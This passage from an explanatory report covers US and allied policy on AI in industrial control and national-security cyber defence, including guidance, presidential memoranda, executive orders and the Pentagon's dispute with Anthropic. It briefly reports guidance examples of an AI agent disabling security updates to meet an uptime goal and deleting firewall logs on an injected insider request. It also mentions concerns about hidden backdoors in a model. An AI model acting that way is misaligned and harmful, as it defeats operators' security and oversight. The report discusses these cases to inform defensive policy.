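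The sentence concerns who makes the decision, so it does not rule out a language model that summarises maintenance records or explains an alarm to a technician. But the agencies list false information given to decision-makers as a cause of unsafe conditions, damaged equipment and halted production, so the risk remains if a person simply accepts the model's explanation.

Models have improved a great deal since December 2025, and a current frontier model would probably make fewer mistakes than the ones the agencies had in mind. This weakens the argument from reliability more than the argument from assurance, because a plant has to show in advance that a safety function will work, and the agencies consider it an open question whether tools for explaining AI decisions are good enough for OT.

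#### Human oversight and manual fallback

The agencies distinguish passive AI, which makes recommendations, from active AI, which directly influences control. Operators can put a passive system's recommendations through their existing procedure for approving changes. The agencies advise caution with active systems because a problem can escalate before anyone notices it. Where AI updates control logic, they want safety limits, readings from other sensors, or changes in the plant's state to trigger a human decision.

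They also want every process that uses AI to be able to return to conventional automation or manual operation. Operators should set the thresholds for switching in advance, such as a level of accuracy below which the plant stops using the model. The document creates no legal requirements, sets no deadline and provides no funding.

### The 2026 guidance on agents

The allied agencies addressed autonomy again in *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which NSA (2026) announced on 30 April. The Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote the guidance with the NSA, CISA and the British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies. The guidance deals mainly with agents in IT and refers readers to the December principles for governing AI in OT.

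It sets stricter limits than the earlier document on what an AI system may do. Organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and a person should approve any high-impact action beforehand. The people who design or run the system must decide which actions need approval, so that an agent cannot classify its own work as harmless. Until standards and testing methods mature, the agencies prioritise resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency.

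Two of their examples could easily happen at industrial plants, which value uptime above almost everything and have difficulty patching. In one, an organisation tells an agent to maximise a system's uptime, and the agent disables security updates to avoid reboots. In the other, an agent with broad permissions installs patches but also deletes the firewall logs, because a malicious insider slipped in a request to do so.

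### A worked example: abnormal readings at a water plant

Suppose a town's water plant has 20 sensors that measure chlorine, flow, pressure and so on once a minute. Engineers install a small predictive model at level 2. It receives a copy of the readings, estimates each one from the others, and flags any reading that is too far from its estimate.

The sensors produce 28,800 readings a day. If the model wrongly flags one normal reading in 2,000, the control room gets about 14 false alarms a day, or one every 100 minutes. If a real fault or intrusion happens once a month, staff will see roughly 430 false alarms for each real one. CISA and its partners tell operators to compare false alarms with the base rate of real events, and warn that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further human error.

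The engineers could make the model wait for three abnormal readings in a row. This would filter out many momentary glitches but add a two-minute delay. It would not help with a dirty sensor that reads low for six hours.

One night the model flags low chlorine in the water leaving the plant. The operator tests a sample with a handheld kit and gets a normal result. She overrides the alarm, records why, and asks someone to clean the sensor. CyberScoop describes a similar industrial case in which staff compare an unusual compressor temperature with readings on the plant floor before taking corrective action. This kind of check takes little effort and doesn't depend on the model or the suspect sensor.

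In August the town starts drawing water from a different well with different chemistry. The model was trained on data from the old well, so it now produces 60 false alarms a day. This is drift, a loss of accuracy that occurs when conditions no longer match the training data. The plant's managers had set a limit of 30 false alarms a day, so the supervisor switches the model off and relies on the older alarms, which sound when a reading crosses a fixed threshold. Engineers then retrain the model and test it before switching it back on.

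Drift that makes a model raise more false alarms is easy to notice. A gradually failing sensor would be worse if engineers retrained the model on its readings. The model would learn to treat the faulty values as normal and raise fewer alarms, which staff could mistake for an improvement.

If the managers let the model close the valve that sends water to the town whenever it flags a reading from any of the 20 sensors, its 14 false alarms a day would become 14 closures, even with its accuracy unchanged. Each closure would leave the town on stored water. A long one could drain the tank and lower the pressure until contaminated groundwater seeps into the pipes, and closing a large valve too quickly can cause a surge that bursts a pipe. The operator's test would come only after the valve had closed, whereas with an alert it comes before any physical effect.

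A model that only raises alerts can work on data that the plant sends out, and the agencies prefer this arrangement because it doesn't need a permanent connection back into the plant. An attacker who took over the model could hide or invent an alarm, but would still have to fool the operator. A model that operates valves needs a route to the controller, which an attacker might also use.

None of this rules out automatic shutdowns. Plants have long used conventional safety systems that close a valve when a reading passes a fixed limit, and engineers can test such a rule at every value that matters. A model that combines 20 readings at once is much harder to test so thoroughly. The agencies accept small predictive models even in some controllers, but want limits on them and a way for people to step in.

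### The case for faster automation

The best argument for giving AI more control is that attackers are already using it. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026) reports that CISA, the FBI and other agencies warned in August 2026 that attackers were using AI to write scripts against Siemens S7 controllers, which are common in water and energy plants. Industrial equipment used to have some protection because few hackers knew how it worked. Security experts told Alspach, for *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (2026), that powerful AI models were removing that barrier while also giving defenders new tools.

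In November, the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, argued in *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* that attackers with AI were moving faster than traditional defences could follow. The paper was published after roundtables with nearly 70 participants, and its 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration included support for AI-enabled defences in OT. The coalition includes security vendors that would gain from such support, but that doesn't make the concern wrong. If an attack takes four minutes and the only operator on duty is driving between two pumping stations, a rule that she must approve every response provides no protection.

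The agencies' response to these warnings has to be inferred from their guidance, most of which was published earlier. They also expect automated errors to happen faster than people can respond, and an error by an AI system in active control of equipment can do the same damage as an attacker. They point out that some AI systems are too slow for the strict timing of industrial control, so adding one does not always speed up the response.

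Attackers hit hundreds of water systems in at least 12 American states in 2026. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reported that many of the affected devices should never have been on the internet, had default passwords or none, and shared a network with other systems. Disconnecting those devices and changing the passwords would probably have prevented more damage than a faster response. This applies less to well-protected plants, where a capable attacker would need a more sophisticated way in.

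The agencies' plan relies on manual operation, which is a weak point. In a SANS Institute survey, only 15 per cent of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours, according to the coalition's report, as cited by The IT Nerd (2026). For most of the others, manual control would be a temporary measure. Faster automation would not solve this problem, and might make it worse if staff got even less practice at manual operation.

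A water plant can get some of the speed of automated defence without giving an AI model control of its machinery. Software could cut the link between the business network and the plant when it detects an intruder, provided that local controllers can keep the water flowing without that link. A false alarm would then leave managers without their remote dashboards for an hour, until an engineer restored the connection. The same action would be dangerous at a plant that depends on remote commands to run its pumps, so each operator would have to test the disconnection before allowing software to trigger it.

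## The 2024 and 2026 national security memoranda

Presidents Biden and Trump both leaned towards large general-purpose models for military and intelligence agencies, whereas the allied agencies that advise industrial plants prefer small predictive models for work close to the machinery. Biden set out his view in National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), signed on 24 October 2024. Trump rescinded NSM-25 on 5 June 2026 and replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

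Both memoranda mainly concern national security systems, the government computers that support intelligence work, military command and weapons. Neither imposes requirements on banks or water companies. They affect infrastructure indirectly, through tasks for the NSA, the Department of Energy and the Department of Homeland Security.

### The security tasks in NSM-25

NSM-25 is the memorandum on AI in national security that Executive Order 14110 had called for. It runs to more than 20 pages and also covers visas for engineers, power for data centres, nuclear risks and international rules. The table lists the tasks in the public text that concern cybersecurity, critical infrastructure or the protection of AI developers.

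| Task | Who | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Review intelligence priorities, to spot foreign threats to the AI industry sooner | National Security Council staff and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence | 22 January 2025 |
| Build the capability for rapid classified tests of how well AI models detect, generate or worsen offensive cyber threats | NSA | 21 February 2025 |
| Issue minimum cybersecurity guidance for AI inside national security systems | Director of the NSA | 23 March 2025 |
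| Test at least two frontier models before release for hacking ability and other dangers, if developers agree | AI Safety Institute, part of NIST | 22 April 2025 |
| Advise developers on measuring and reducing such risks | AI Safety Institute | 22 April 2025 |
| List the critical points in the AI supply chain and the ways foreign actors could disrupt them | Office of the Director of National Intelligence | 22 April 2025 |
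| Consider whether a foreign investment would give access to AI trade secrets | Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States | No date |
| Publish guidance on known weaknesses in AI systems, and study those that AI may create in critical infrastructure | Department of Defense, CISA, FBI and NSA | No date |
| Continue applying the AI Safety Institute's guidance to infrastructure | CISA | Ongoing |

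The public text doesn't specifically direct any agency to use AI to find flaws in its own software or watch its own networks. The NSA's testing task comes closest because it includes a model's ability to detect threats, but Biden's explanation of the tests mentions only how much misused AI could speed up attacks. The memorandum's classified annex, which covers adversaries' use of AI among other subjects, may contain defensive tasks.

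Three of the tasks protect AI developers from foreign spies. Biden was particularly concerned about what he called critical technical artifacts, information that would make a powerful model much cheaper to recreate or use. The main example is a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. A foreign intelligence service that copied the weights would get the model without paying to train it. If the model was good at finding software flaws, the service could use it to attack the networks that the original was helping to defend.

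Trump took office 88 days after Biden signed the memorandum, two days before the earliest deadline in the table, so his administration inherited all of these tasks. NSM-25 formally stayed in force for another 16 months.

### The argument for shared general models

In section 1(g) of NSM-25, Biden wrote that as AI becomes more general, many agency functions so far served by "individual bespoke tools" (essentially purpose-built systems) might be better served by systems that rely, at least in part, on "a shared, multi-purpose AI capability".

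The qualification "at least in part" allows pipelines that combine a shared model with other tools. For example, an intrusion monitor could keep its conventional detector and send only the alerts to a shared model, which would explain them to an analyst. Biden also said the change would succeed only if the government redesigned its organisation and its handling of information. He told the Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to write guidance that would let several agencies develop, buy and use general-purpose systems together, with controls on sensitive data. A group of chief AI officers from the agencies was to report on progress every year.

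The reasons were largely economic. Biden wanted the government to benefit from the "generality and economies of scale" of frontier models. If five agencies each need software to review code, explain suspicious files and draft incident reports, using a separate tool for each job would mean buying 15 products, approving them for secret networks and keeping them up to date. One shared model could replace all 15, and a better version could improve every job at once. Each agency would still have to test the model on each job, since a model that reviews code well may be bad at explaining malware.

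Sharing a model also spreads its failures. A trick that makes the shared model overlook malicious code could affect all five agencies, whereas a fault in one of the 15 separate tools affects only one task at one agency. Attackers would have more reason to study a model that all five agencies use.

The argument works better for some defensive tasks than for others. Code review and incident reports require broad knowledge, and staff can check the results. A sensor that inspects millions of connections a day mostly has to be fast and cheap to run, so a small detector will probably remain the better choice. Biden's wording allows for this, but he offered no costs or test results to show which functions should move to a shared model.

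### NSPM-11 and commercial AI

Trump organised NSPM-11 under four headings: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Under adoption, he told agencies to make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to national security staff without delay.

Under section 2(b), on adaptation, agencies should adapt commercial or open-source AI from a range of large and small suppliers. If security or the mission rules out a commercial product, they may use a customised version or build a system themselves. For example, an agency that studies captured malware on an isolated network might qualify if the standard product works only through the vendor's cloud.

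Section 1(g) of Biden's memorandum distinguishes general systems from single-purpose ones, whereas section 2(b) of Trump's distinguishes commercial systems from those that the government customises or builds. A commercial anomaly detector with only one function satisfies section 2(b), and Trump's instruction that agencies choose technology "optimized for" its intended use supports that reading. His preference for general models comes from the adoption section. Trump kept some of Biden's reasoning about sharing by requiring agencies that customise or build a system to make it available for other missions where possible.

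| | NSM-25 (2024) | NSPM-11 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred AI | Shared general-purpose systems, possibly combined with other tools | Frontier models, and commercial or open-source products first |
| Custom or in-house systems | Expected to give way to shared systems in many functions | Allowed where security or the mission rules out commercial products |
| Public task to defend networks with AI | None | None |
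| Help for AI developers | Intelligence on foreign threats, supply-chain analysis, investment reviews | Shared threat intelligence, joint testing, help with vetting staff and securing data centres |
| Suppliers | Competition and joint purchasing | Several vendors, none able to disable a system or change it without approval |
| Limits on use | Prohibited uses, extra checks on "high-impact" uses, a yearly inventory of them | Existing law, commanders' accountability, a new governance policy to follow |

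Trump wanted agencies to adopt new models quickly and from more than one company. They had 120 days to update their procurement so that national security staff would no longer have weaker models than the public. They were also to start exchanging data and models across separate secure networks. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* says that in May 2026 the Pentagon had already announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their products on its classified networks. Executive Order 14409, also from June, separately covers early government access to new models.

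### Control over vendors

Section 2(c) contains Trump's main answer to the risk of relying on companies. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

How hard this is depends on where the model runs. If an agency uses a model through the vendor's cloud, the vendor could close the account or replace the model overnight. A new version might be better in general but worse at the agency's particular job. If the agency keeps a copy on its own machines, the vendor can't cut off access or replace the model. Open-source models make this easy, since an agency can download one and keep it indefinitely.

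Government control over models slows updates. If a vendor corrects a weakness that lets attackers manipulate its model, defenders can't use the new version until the agency approves it. Trump also wants the newest models available without delay, so the government needs people who can test each version quickly.

The clause also does not cover refusals that developers train into a model before the government receives it. A model that won't analyse a piece of malware can hold up an investigation even though the vendor has changed nothing since delivery. The remedy is to test the model on the actual job before relying on it.

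As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policies in section 2. This provision, covered in the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, extends to subcontractors. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year, for instance to share threat intelligence or test a product. These exceptions keep cyber defenders from suddenly losing a useful tool, although they would still need a replacement.

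### Testing methods and help for AI companies

The NSA, the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI before and after agencies deploy it. They also had to write a joint strategy setting basic security practices for AI. A separate plan for more secure computing was to include a test range where agencies could try AI on national security tasks.

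Common methods would make it easier to compare vendors. If three agencies test three code-review models on different samples, officials can learn little from the results about which model is best. Testing all three on the same set of planted flaws would let officials compare how many each model finds and how many false reports it makes. Trump did not set such measures himself or specify a score that a system had to reach.

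Trump's memorandum offers AI companies more practical help than Biden's did. Officials had 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies, through the NSA's AI Security Center and other bodies, to protect the companies' technology. Officials might share intelligence, attack a company's models in joint exercises to find weaknesses, or help vet its staff. Trump singled out malicious distillation, in which a rival trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Agencies that rely on commercial models have good reason to do this work, because a break-in at the developer could compromise a model before it reaches a government network.

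### What happened to the deadlines

Trump set dates for 11 tasks, and all of them have passed.

- **3 September 2026:** an update to the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, a policy for governing AI in national security systems, a classified annex, and the plan for secure computing.
- **3 October 2026:** faster procurement, partnerships with AI companies, data and model exchanges, the security strategy, the testing methods, a reserve of outside experts, and a training curriculum.

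No new version of Directive 3000.09 appears to be public. The existing one dates from January 2023, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The update was still pending on 24 July, when *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) examined the disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means. The directive covers weapons, so an update might not settle how much software may do alone when defending a network.

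The other tasks are harder for the public to track. The annex is secret, and faster procurement may not produce a single document to publish. Officials had to submit the security strategy and the testing methods for review before publication, and Trump wanted the methods published only "where appropriate". The public can't tell whether a missing document is late or classified, so these deadlines put less pressure on officials than they seem to. NSPM-11 also provides no money of its own.

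### The dispute with Anthropic

A few months before Trump signed NSPM-11, the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, one of its main AI suppliers. The most detailed public account is in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's family of general-purpose models, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

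Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, asked for a contract that allowed all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible.

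On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk on 3 March.

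#### Could the vendor switch the model off?

Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the Pentagon's justification, warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during military operations. He also said Claude might have hidden biases or backdoors. If Claude were disabled during a cyberattack, defenders using it for monitoring would lose that tool.

Anthropic, however, showed the California court, without contradiction, that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and could not see the Pentagon's prompts. To replace a model, it had to train and deliver a new one, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each model before approving it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. On this evidence, the Pentagon already had most of the technical control that Trump would later demand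 in section 2(c).

The Pentagon still depends on Anthropic, because a model that the company can't alter doesn't improve, and only the company can supply the next version. Testing also can't prove that a model has no hidden behaviour, so the Pentagon still has to place some trust in the developer. But both problems apply to every outside supplier of frontier models, and the court found nothing to suggest that Anthropic would sabotage its product.

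It's unclear whether a contract term forbidding a lawful use would break Trump's rule that no company may be able to "prevent use" of a system. If the rule covers only technical means, Anthropic's terms would have complied, since the company could not enforce them through the software.

#### The cost of losing a supplier

In this case the government cut off the supply, and Anthropic offered to help it move to another vendor. The Treasury stopped using Claude within a week. DHS leaders ordered firewall blocks for all department staff, which would include those at CISA, and the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons agency issued stop-work orders. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude.

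Depending on a shared general model is riskier than depending on a single-purpose tool because losing the model affects many jobs at once. An agency that had built a pipeline around Claude would have had to switch to another model, adjust the instructions and repeat its tests. Having eight suppliers under contract helps only if a second model has already passed the tests for the same job. Britain wants a sovereign AI capability, which is another response to this problem but a much more expensive one.

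The government soon had reason to work with Anthropic again. On 7 April the company announced a programme to use its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity. According to news reports cited by the court, the NSA and NASA began deploying Mythos around the same time, and the White House budget office was preparing rules for other agencies to use it. This supports Biden's prediction that general models would take over specialist work. It also shows a limit to buying from several vendors, since a substitute model may draft reports well enough but find fewer software flaws.

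#### Where the court cases stand

Anthropic challenged the Pentagon under two procurement laws in two courts, which reached opposite results. On 27 August 2026 the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, and that Hegseth had violated the law under which he made one of his designations.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the conclusion that continuing to use Claude was a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the majority considered it the secretary's responsibility to balance the risks of new technology. The judges had been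 similarly cautious in April, when they refused to suspend the designation during an active military conflict.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026) that it would probably agree to a rehearing. Until it does, the September ruling stands, and Pentagon suppliers know that a disagreement over contract terms can lead to exclusion.

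### Criticism and the administration's case

Civil liberties groups objected to Trump's removal of safeguards in NSM-25. The Electronic Privacy Information Center complained in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the 2026 memorandum only pays lip service to constitutional rights and privacy. NSM-25 had required agencies to follow a list of prohibited uses, apply minimum safeguards to high-impact uses, including human oversight and continuing monitoring, and ensure that whistleblowers had enough protection.

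The White House fact sheet released the day Trump signed the memorandum says that civil liberties are "non-negotiable" and that commanders and agency heads remain accountable for respecting them. NSPM-11 forbids using AI for censorship, ideological bias, or unauthorised or unlawful surveillance. This commitment doesn't resolve Anthropic's objection that some AI surveillance may be lawful only because the law is out of date. Cyber defence raises the same issue, since a model that monitors a network for intruders may also read employees' messages. The new governance policy could restore some of the old safeguards.

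The administration also accused Biden of burdening agencies with "ideological mandates" and making them dependent on single vendors. The second charge is hard to reconcile with NSM-25, in which Biden asked procurement officials to seek a wide range of AI systems and make it easier for inexperienced companies to compete. But joint purchasing could have concentrated business in a few large suppliers, so the concern is reasonable even if Biden did not intend that outcome.

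Others welcomed at least part of the change of pace. Rocco, in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, saw progress in modernising defence and intelligence institutions. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption. Slow adoption also carries risks for defenders, because attackers don't wait for an agency to complete its internal processes.

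Assurance is the weakest part of Trump's plan. Agencies must make sure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, but section 5(d) of NSPM-11 also tells them to prioritise research into technologies that would make it so. This may not matter much for a code-review model, because engineers can test every patch it proposes, but it matters more for a model with permission to disconnect machines during an intrusion. Trump told agencies to adopt frontier models without delay, before the common testing methods were due, and did not say which uses should wait for those methods.

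## US cyber orders and strategies, January 2025 to March 2026

President Biden signed Executive Order 14144 on cybersecurity on 16 January 2025, four days before he left office. Unlike the public text of NSM-25, it directed departments to use AI for defence, for specific uses and by set dates. President Trump removed most of those instructions in June 2025. His administration's broader plans, published in July 2025 and March 2026, again included AI-enabled defence, but in general terms.

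### Biden's list in Executive Order 14144

In Section 6 of the order (Federal Register, 2025), Biden said that AI might find new vulnerabilities quickly, detect threats on a larger scale and automate cyber defence. He then gave departments a series of tasks.

The most specific was a pilot in the energy sector, where the Department of Energy's 2024 assessment had already listed security monitoring as a beneficial use of AI. The department was to launch the pilot with DARPA and DHS, involve private infrastructure companies where appropriate, and assess the results. Biden suggested three uses:

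- vulnerability detection
- automatic patch management
- identifying and categorising anomalous and malicious activity on IT or OT systems.

Biden wrote that the pilot "may include" these uses, so the department could have dropped any of them. Automatic patching was the boldest, because plants need a long time to test an update and schedule an outage. But Biden mentioned OT only when discussing monitoring, so the department could have limited automatic patching to office computers. He did not say whether a person had to approve each patch.

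The department had to launch the pilot within 180 days of the end of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a contest to build AI that finds and fixes software flaws. Waiting for the contest to finish in August 2025 would have let the department use the results, but it also left the decision to launch the pilot entirely to the next administration.

Biden gave the Department of Defense until 13 October 2025 to set up a programme using "advanced AI models for cyber defense", which probably meant frontier models. No other task in the section indicates a kind of AI. Biden set no functions or measures for the programme. Another clause exempted national security systems from this part of the order, so on a literal reading the programme would not have covered the department's most sensitive networks.

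NIST, the Department of Energy, DHS and the National Science Foundation had until 15 June to direct funding towards large labelled datasets for cyber defence research. The labels mark each record as an attack or normal activity. Developers can use them to train a purpose-built detector, and anyone can use them to measure how many attacks a detector or a frontier model misses. The four bodies also had to open existing datasets to academic researchers, as far as business confidentiality and national security allowed.

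By the same date they had to prioritise research on four topics:

- ways for people and AI to work together on defensive analysis
- the security of AI coding assistants and the code they write
- methods for designing secure AI systems
- preventing, handling and recovering from incidents that involve AI systems.

Only the first is directly about using AI for defence. It is also relevant to an analyst with a thousand alerts to review, because a better way of presenting alerts might save as much time as a better detector.

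Finally, the Pentagon, DHS and the Director of National Intelligence had to add flaws in AI software to their existing procedures for managing vulnerabilities. This included sharing indicators of compromise, the traces that show someone has broken into a system. Biden provided no new money for any of these tasks.

### What Trump cut in June 2025

Trump signed Executive Order 14306 on 6 June 2025, nine days before several deadlines in Biden's order. He kept Biden's order in force but edited it line by line (Congressional Research Service, *Changes to National Cyber Policy in the Trump Administration*, 2025). The table compares the AI section of Biden's order with its replacement (Federal Register, *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity*, 2025).

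| Item | Biden's text, January 2025 | Trump's text, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What AI could do | Find new vulnerabilities, detect more threats, automate defence | Kept, without the word "new" |
| General instruction | Speed up AI development and explore its use in defending infrastructure | Deleted |
| Energy pilot | Launch within 180 days of the end of DARPA's contest | Deleted |
| Defense Department programme | Set up by 13 October 2025 | Deleted |
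| New labelled datasets | Prioritise funding by 15 June 2025 | Deleted |
| Existing datasets | Open to academics by 15 June 2025 | Kept, due 1 November 2025 |
| Research priorities | Four topics by 15 June 2025 | Deleted |
| Flaws in AI software | Add to existing procedures by 15 June 2025 | Kept, due 1 November 2025, with more White House offices involved |

After these edits, the order still described what AI could do for defenders, but it no longer required any department to use AI for those purposes. The Congressional Research Service summarised the change as limiting agencies' AI work to improving the automation of cybersecurity. That overstates what remained, because neither of the two remaining tasks automates anything. IT Brew's *Five takeaways from the latest Trump executive order on cyber* (2025) says Trump added the dataset task, but Biden had already ordered it.

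#### The administration's reasons

The White House fact sheet on the order says Trump was refocusing AI work on identifying and managing vulnerabilities "rather than censorship". This is one of two reasons in the fact sheet that might apply to the AI section, but it doesn't fit the deleted text, which has nothing about censorship or online speech. Vulnerability detection was the first use Biden had suggested for the energy pilot, so deleting the pilot removed work of the kind the White House said it wanted.

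The other reason is more plausible. The White House accused Biden of micromanaging technical decisions that departments could make better, because they can weigh one use of their budget against another. A department that has to run a pilot without new money must take staff and funds from other work, which may be more useful. Still, the micromanagement was fairly light, since Biden had let the Department of Energy choose the uses and had not specified a kind of AI.

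#### Whether the energy pilot ran

The pilot almost certainly never ran as Biden ordered it. DARPA awarded the contest's prizes in August 2025, which would have given the department 180 days, until early February 2026, to launch the pilot, but Trump had deleted the clause two months earlier. The Congressional Research Service noted in June 2025 that many of the efforts in Biden's order had not started or had not been taken up by the new administration.

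The Department of Energy could still run a similar project, but Trump had removed the requirement to do so and to assess the results. Losing the assessment may matter more than losing the project, because many vendors offer utilities AI tools, but utilities have much less independent evidence of how those tools perform on a working plant's network.

In September 2026 the Center for Internet Security (2026), a non-profit, announced a partly similar AI cyber defence pilot with OpenAI for state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. It started 15 months after Trump's edits and is not specific to energy, so it may reveal little about power stations.

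#### Supporters and critics

Few people commented publicly on the pilot. CyberScoop's *The overlooked changes that two Trump executive orders could bring to cybersecurity* (2025) lists the pilot's deletion among the order's biggest potential changes but quotes nobody for or against it. Most of the debate was about larger cuts, such as Trump's removal of a rule requiring software vendors to certify their security practices to the government.

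Some of the broader comments apply to AI. Jim Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis told CyberScoop that Trump's team would find its goals easier to reach because it was promising to do less. The law firm WilmerHale saw a pattern of removing requirements that the administration considered barriers to private sector growth, while keeping those that protect the government's own systems. That pattern explains the end of vendor certification better than the end of the energy pilot, which imposed no requirements on companies. Nicholas Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, whose *Rapid Reaction* (2025) goes through the edits, found it unsurprising that Trump would change an order Biden had issued so late.

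Critics doubted that the government could carry out even the shorter list. Representative Eric Swalwell, the senior Democrat on the House cyber subcommittee, said CISA had lost a third of its workforce, and that even if Trump's AI goals were sincere he had "gutted the staff needed to meet them". Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies saw a contradiction in giving NIST more work while proposing to cut it by around 20 per cent. NIST was one of the four bodies responsible for opening up datasets, which was one of the two AI tasks that Trump kept.

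### The AI Action Plan of July 2025

Seven weeks after cutting Biden's list, the administration published its AI Action Plan, a set of recommendations for federal agencies. The plan's section on critical infrastructure cybersecurity, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), calls AI systems "excellent defensive tools" that can help infrastructure owners with little money keep up with new threats. The section restored some of the praise for AI that Trump had deleted from Biden's order in June.

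The recommendations that follow do little to give such owners tools. The first is to create an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). An ISAC is a hub where companies in one sector, such as banking or water, warn each other about threats. The AI-ISAC would circulate information about AI security threats across all sectors. DHS would lead it, with NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the national cyber director's office. DHS would also publish guidance on AI-specific vulnerabilities, and federal agencies would use existing channels to tell companies about the AI vulnerabilities they knew of.

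A separate section covers incidents in which AI systems fail or come under attack. CISA would revise its response playbooks so that an agency's head of information security consults its chief AI officer. NIST would work with industry to include AI in response teams' standards and equipment, including the "fly-away kits" that responders take to a victim's site. These preparations are sensible, but like the three recommendations on infrastructure, they mostly concern the security of AI itself.

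The plan's cyber sections don't specify a kind of AI, but the administration linked AI's value in cyber defence to its improving skill at coding, which suggests general-purpose models. Elsewhere in the plan, it wanted all federal employees who could benefit from frontier language models to have access to them. It also admitted that developers often cannot explain why such a model produced a particular output, and that this makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake. It proposed a DARPA programme to make models easier to understand and control.

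Two other recommendations might have made up for what Trump had deleted in June. Under the first, the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation would invest in testbeds for trying out AI in secure, real-world settings, but the examples given are agriculture, transport and healthcare. Under the second, the Pentagon would list priority tasks to automate with AI, but the recommendation doesn't mention cyber defence. Officials could add defensive work to either.

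None of the plan's cyber recommendations has a budget or a deadline. White House officials expected agencies to carry out the plan's policies over the following six to twelve months, or by about July 2026, according to the law firm Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*.

### The Cyber Strategy of March 2026

The White House's *President Trump’s Cyber Strategy for America* (2026), published on 6 March, replaced Biden's 2023 national strategy. It is a few pages long and has six "pillars", two of which include using AI for cyber defence. Under the pillar on federal networks, the White House promised to adopt "AI-powered cybersecurity solutions" and to make it easier for new suppliers to sell to the government. Under the pillar on emerging technologies, it promised AI tools to "detect, divert, and deceive" attackers. A defender might do this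 by setting up a fake server that looks valuable and watching what an intruder does there.

Under the same pillar, the White House said it would rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI to "securely scale network defense and disruption". "Disruption" presumably means interfering with attackers' own systems, a goal found elsewhere in the strategy. An agent that does this can cause more accidental harm than one that reviews logs, because criminals often attack from hijacked computers, which could belong to a hospital. Apart from the word "securely", the White House set no limits on what agents may do. Eight weeks later, CISA, the NSA and their allies advised organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks. Agencies can follow both the strategy and the guidance only if they limit rapid adoption to such tasks.

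| Use of AI | Order 14144 | Order 14306 | Action Plan | Cyber Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding software flaws | Optional part of the energy pilot | Possible benefit | No mention | No mention |
| Installing patches automatically | Optional part of the energy pilot | No mention | No mention | No mention |
| Detecting intruders | Optional part of the energy pilot | Possible benefit | No mention | Goal |
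| Deceiving intruders | No mention | No mention | No mention | Goal |
| AI agents for defence | No mention | No mention | No mention | Goal |

By March 2026 the emphasis had moved from finding and fixing flaws towards dealing with intruders, where it is much harder to check whether the AI was right. The intended beneficiary had also changed. Biden's pilot was for energy companies, whereas the strategy's pillar on critical infrastructure does not mention AI. The pillar's goals are to harden power grids, water utilities and hospitals, replace products from hostile countries and recover quickly from attacks. Infrastructure operators might still benefit from the strategy's AI goals under emerging technologies, because those goals are not limited to federal networks.

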